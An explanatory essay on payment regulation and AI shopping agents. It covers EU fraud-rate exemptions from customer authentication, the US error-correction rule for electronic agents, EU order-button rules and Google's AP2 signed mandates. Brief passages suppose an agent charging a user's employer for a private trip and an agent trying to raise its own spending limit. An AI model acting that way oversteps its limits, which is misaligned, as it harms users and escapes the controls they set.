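A provider can treat an online payment as low-risk only if three conditions hold. The payment must be no larger than €500. The provider must analyse it in real time and find no warning sign, such as unusual spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk location. The provider's fraud rate must be at or below the limit for that amount. This rate is the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent online payments over 90 days, divided by the value of all its online payments of the same type.

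Multiplying each limit by the largest payment it covers gives the expected loss:

| Payments up to | Card: highest fraud rate | Card: expected loss | Bank transfer: highest fraud rate | Bank transfer: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

The fraud-rate limits get stricter as the amount grows. The expected loss stays around two cents for bank transfers, but for cards it is 13 to 15 cents in the two lower bands and 5 cents in the top one. If the rule held the loss at 13 cents for cards, a provider could skip the check on a €500 payment with a fraud rate of 0.026 percent, more than two and a half times the actual limit.

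These figures are averages over all of a provider's online payments of one type, including those it checked. An individual payment can be far riskier, so the provider also has to calculate a risk score for each one.

A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the limit for a payment band must report it immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for that band and must resume checking those payments until its rate has been low enough for a full quarter. An AI company could tie an agent's freedom to buy without asking to its record in the same way. However, confirming an error rate below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 purchases without a mistake.

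Payments of up to €30 have a separate exemption that does not depend on the fraud rate. The provider can skip the check if the customer's payments since the last check total no more than €100, or number no more than five.

A new EU Payment Services Regulation will replace the law behind these rules, but it does not set new bands. Under the agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026), future exemptions may depend on the fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The European Banking Authority will have a year from the law's entry into force to draft the details. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still has to vote. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be late 2028 if it enters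 into force in early 2027.

### The right person and the right purchase

An identity check can't show whether the account holder is buying what she meant to buy. The fraud rate counts only unauthorised and fraudulent payments, so it excludes mistakes such as approving a ticket for the wrong Friday.

A provider could therefore have a low fraud rate while its customers' agents often bought the wrong things. If an agent misunderstood one order in a hundred, the expected loss on a €500 nonrefundable purchase would be €5, a hundred times the 5 cents of fraud that the top card band allows.

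Under EU rules, a provider that applies strong customer authentication to an online payment must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The code that approves the payment works only for that amount and payee. If a customer approves €400 to an airline and her AI agent then tries to book a €450 flight, the code will not work. But it will work if the agent books a €400 flight with the same airline on the wrong date, because the code is not tied to the date.

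Agents also complicate the identity check. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether a check on an agent's payment should authenticate the consumer or the authority she has given the agent. Authenticating the consumer helps little if she approved the agent's access weeks ago and doesn't know about today's purchase. Checking the agent's authority requires a record of what she allowed it to do.

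### A chance to correct the order

Other laws deal with customers' own mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers people who make an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", a 1990s term that includes simple programs such as an automated order page. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002) gives Colorado's version of section 10 of the act, with the official comment.

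The comment describes a buyer who types 1,000 when he wants 100 widgets. If he is an individual ordering from an automated system that gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, he can cancel the order. To do so, he must promptly tell the seller about the mistake, return or destroy the widgets as the seller instructs, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't take away this right in its contract terms.

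A seller can avoid the rule by adding a confirmation screen that shows the order details. The buyer then has to rely on the general law of mistake, even if he clicked through the screen without reading it. Sellers therefore have a good reason to add the screen but little reason to make errors easy to notice.

The section helps much less when the buyer has an agent of her own. The comment says that this right covers only errors by individuals, and that an electronic agent's error is a "system error". The woman may be able to cancel if she types the wrong date into an airline's automated booking page, but if her own agent chooses the wrong date, she has to rely on other rules, such as the general law of mistake. Another section of the act allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what either of them did.

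EU law focuses more on the moment of ordering. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online sellers to give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before they order. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires sellers to show the main features of the purchase and the total price just before the consumer orders. The order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, and if it isn't, the consumer is not bound by the order. The button rule applies to airline tickets, although the directive's 14-day right to cancel does not.

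A clear button helps only if the person who will pay sees it. When an agent presses the button, the shop may have followed the rule even though the consumer saw neither the button nor the price. The directive requires the consumer to acknowledge the obligation to pay, and it is uncertain whether an agent can do that for a consumer who has given it only a general instruction.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, offer sellers a choice of safeguards. Criterion 3.3.4 applies to pages where users make legal commitments or financial transactions, or change or delete their stored data. Such a page must meet at least one of three conditions:

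- **Reversible:** the user can undo the submission.
- **Checked:** the page checks the user's input for errors and lets them correct any it finds.
- **Confirmed:** the user can review, confirm and correct the information before the final submission.

For a nonrefundable ticket, the "checked" option can miss a serious mistake. Software can reject 31 June because the date does not exist, but it will accept 12 June even if the woman wanted 5 June. A review screen at least gives her a chance to notice the error.

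### Signed limits for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is a standard for recording what a user has authorised an agent to buy. It links two digital records, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the user is present, she approves the finished order. According to Eco, a company that sells payment technology, the agent then sends the signed Payment Mandate to the service that holds the user's payment details. That service verifies it and issues a credential for the payment. The agent passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the order matches the one it created. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, the Checkout Mandate must contain the full terms of the order and the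 shop's signature. The signed terms are evidence against the shop if it later claims to have offered different ones.

If the user is away, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of approving a particular order. These can list the shops the agent may use and the items it may buy. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of a shopper who wants limited-edition trainers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. If the agent stopped to ask her for confirmation then, she could miss the purchase.

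| | Confirmation at purchase | Authority given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One finished order | Limits on future orders |
| What she can see | The exact item and price | Only the limits |
| What the record can stop | An order that differs from the one she approved | An order outside the limits |
| What can still go wrong | She approves the wrong order without noticing | The agent buys the wrong thing within the limits |

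Limits help only with what they specify. If the woman allows "a Friday flight to Lisbon for up to €450", both Fridays qualify. The limit would stop the agent from buying a €2,000 ticket, but not a €400 ticket for the wrong date. Adding the date to the mandate would make clear which Friday she means. But if the agent drafts the mandate and fills in the wrong date, she has to notice the mistake before she signs.

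It is easier to set clear limits on some tasks than on others. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes two hypothetical agents, one that pays every invoice matching an approved purchase order and one that books the cheapest journey to meet a set of preferences. Software can compare an invoice with a purchase order, but whether a 5 a.m. departure with two changes meets someone's preferences is a matter of interpretation, even when the preferences have been signed.

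AP2 also lets the agent choose an open mandate whose limits fit the order, and the specification has no rule for choosing when several fit. A user might have one mandate for work travel and another for holidays, and the agent could charge her employer for a private trip while staying within the limits of both.

Authorizing payments in advance is hard to reconcile with an identity check that covers an exact amount and payee. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the existing rules suit payments that people start themselves better than agents that make several purchases for a consumer. The new EU text allows some payments without a new check each time, for example when a shop charges a customer under an earlier agreement. A customer who sets up such an agreement online with her payment provider's involvement must authenticate herself at that point.

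The EU text also gives users some control over how much an agent could spend. Payment providers must let customers set a maximum per payment or per period, and must refuse any payment above it. Raising the maximum online requires strong customer authentication and takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has adjusted or switched off the delay. Changes to the delay are also subject to it. An agent would therefore have trouble raising its own spending limit immediately, provided that it could not complete the authentication alone.

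### Who pays for a misunderstood order

The law is clearest about fraud. Under the EU text, the payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone stole her card or login details, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. If she denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that she did, and a record that she passed the identity check is not necessarily enough. Current EU law has similar rules.

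The text also makes providers bear the risk of skipping the check. If the customer's provider or the shop's provider uses an exemption, the customer does not pay for the resulting fraud. If the shop's provider used the exemption, it must compensate the customer's provider.

It is unclear how these rules apply when an agent misunderstands its user. Under current EU law, according to the law firm Ashurst, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented in the form agreed with her provider. Under the new text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent. A €600 payment by an agent with a €450 limit may well be unauthorised under that rule. But an agent that buys a €400 ticket for the wrong Friday had permission to buy a ticket, so the woman would have to argue that her consent covered only the Friday she meant.

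| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses her payment details | In the EU, normally her payment provider, apart from up to €50 in some cases |
| She mistypes an order on an automated page with no chance to correct it | In most US states, the seller, if she acts promptly and meets the other conditions |
| An EU shop's button doesn't make clear that she has to pay | The shop, because she is not bound by the order |
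| Her agent exceeds a limit she signed | Not settled, but the signed record supports her claim |
| Her agent buys the wrong thing within her limits | Not settled, and the signed record may count against her |

The new EU text includes another refund right that might cover some agents' purchases. It applies to payments made by or through the seller when the customer did not approve an exact amount and the price was higher than she could reasonably have expected. It would not cover a ticket for the wrong Friday if the fare was what she expected.

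US law is also unsettled. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that an agent can't be held responsible, so the loss has to fall on a person or company. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, and that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed mandates would help, but only with the details they contain. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

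A New York enforcement attorney on the panel said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, draws a related distinction: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Both positions are easiest to apply when the user gave a precise instruction. If she said only "Friday", the agent may not have exceeded her instruction. The company could say she was vague, and she could say the agent should have asked.

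Under the EU rule on skipped identity checks, a provider that skips the check saves its customer some trouble but pays for any resulting fraud, so it has a reason to weigh the two. A company whose agent buys without asking also saves the user a question, but if the user pays for every misunderstanding, the company has much less reason to set the confidence threshold high enough. A similar rule making the company pay would correct that, at least for purchases where the agent could have asked. But it could also make agents ask about every small purchase, and it would give users less reason to read what they approve. The rule could limit both effects by applying only above a small amount, and only when the agent had not shown the user the detail it got wrong.
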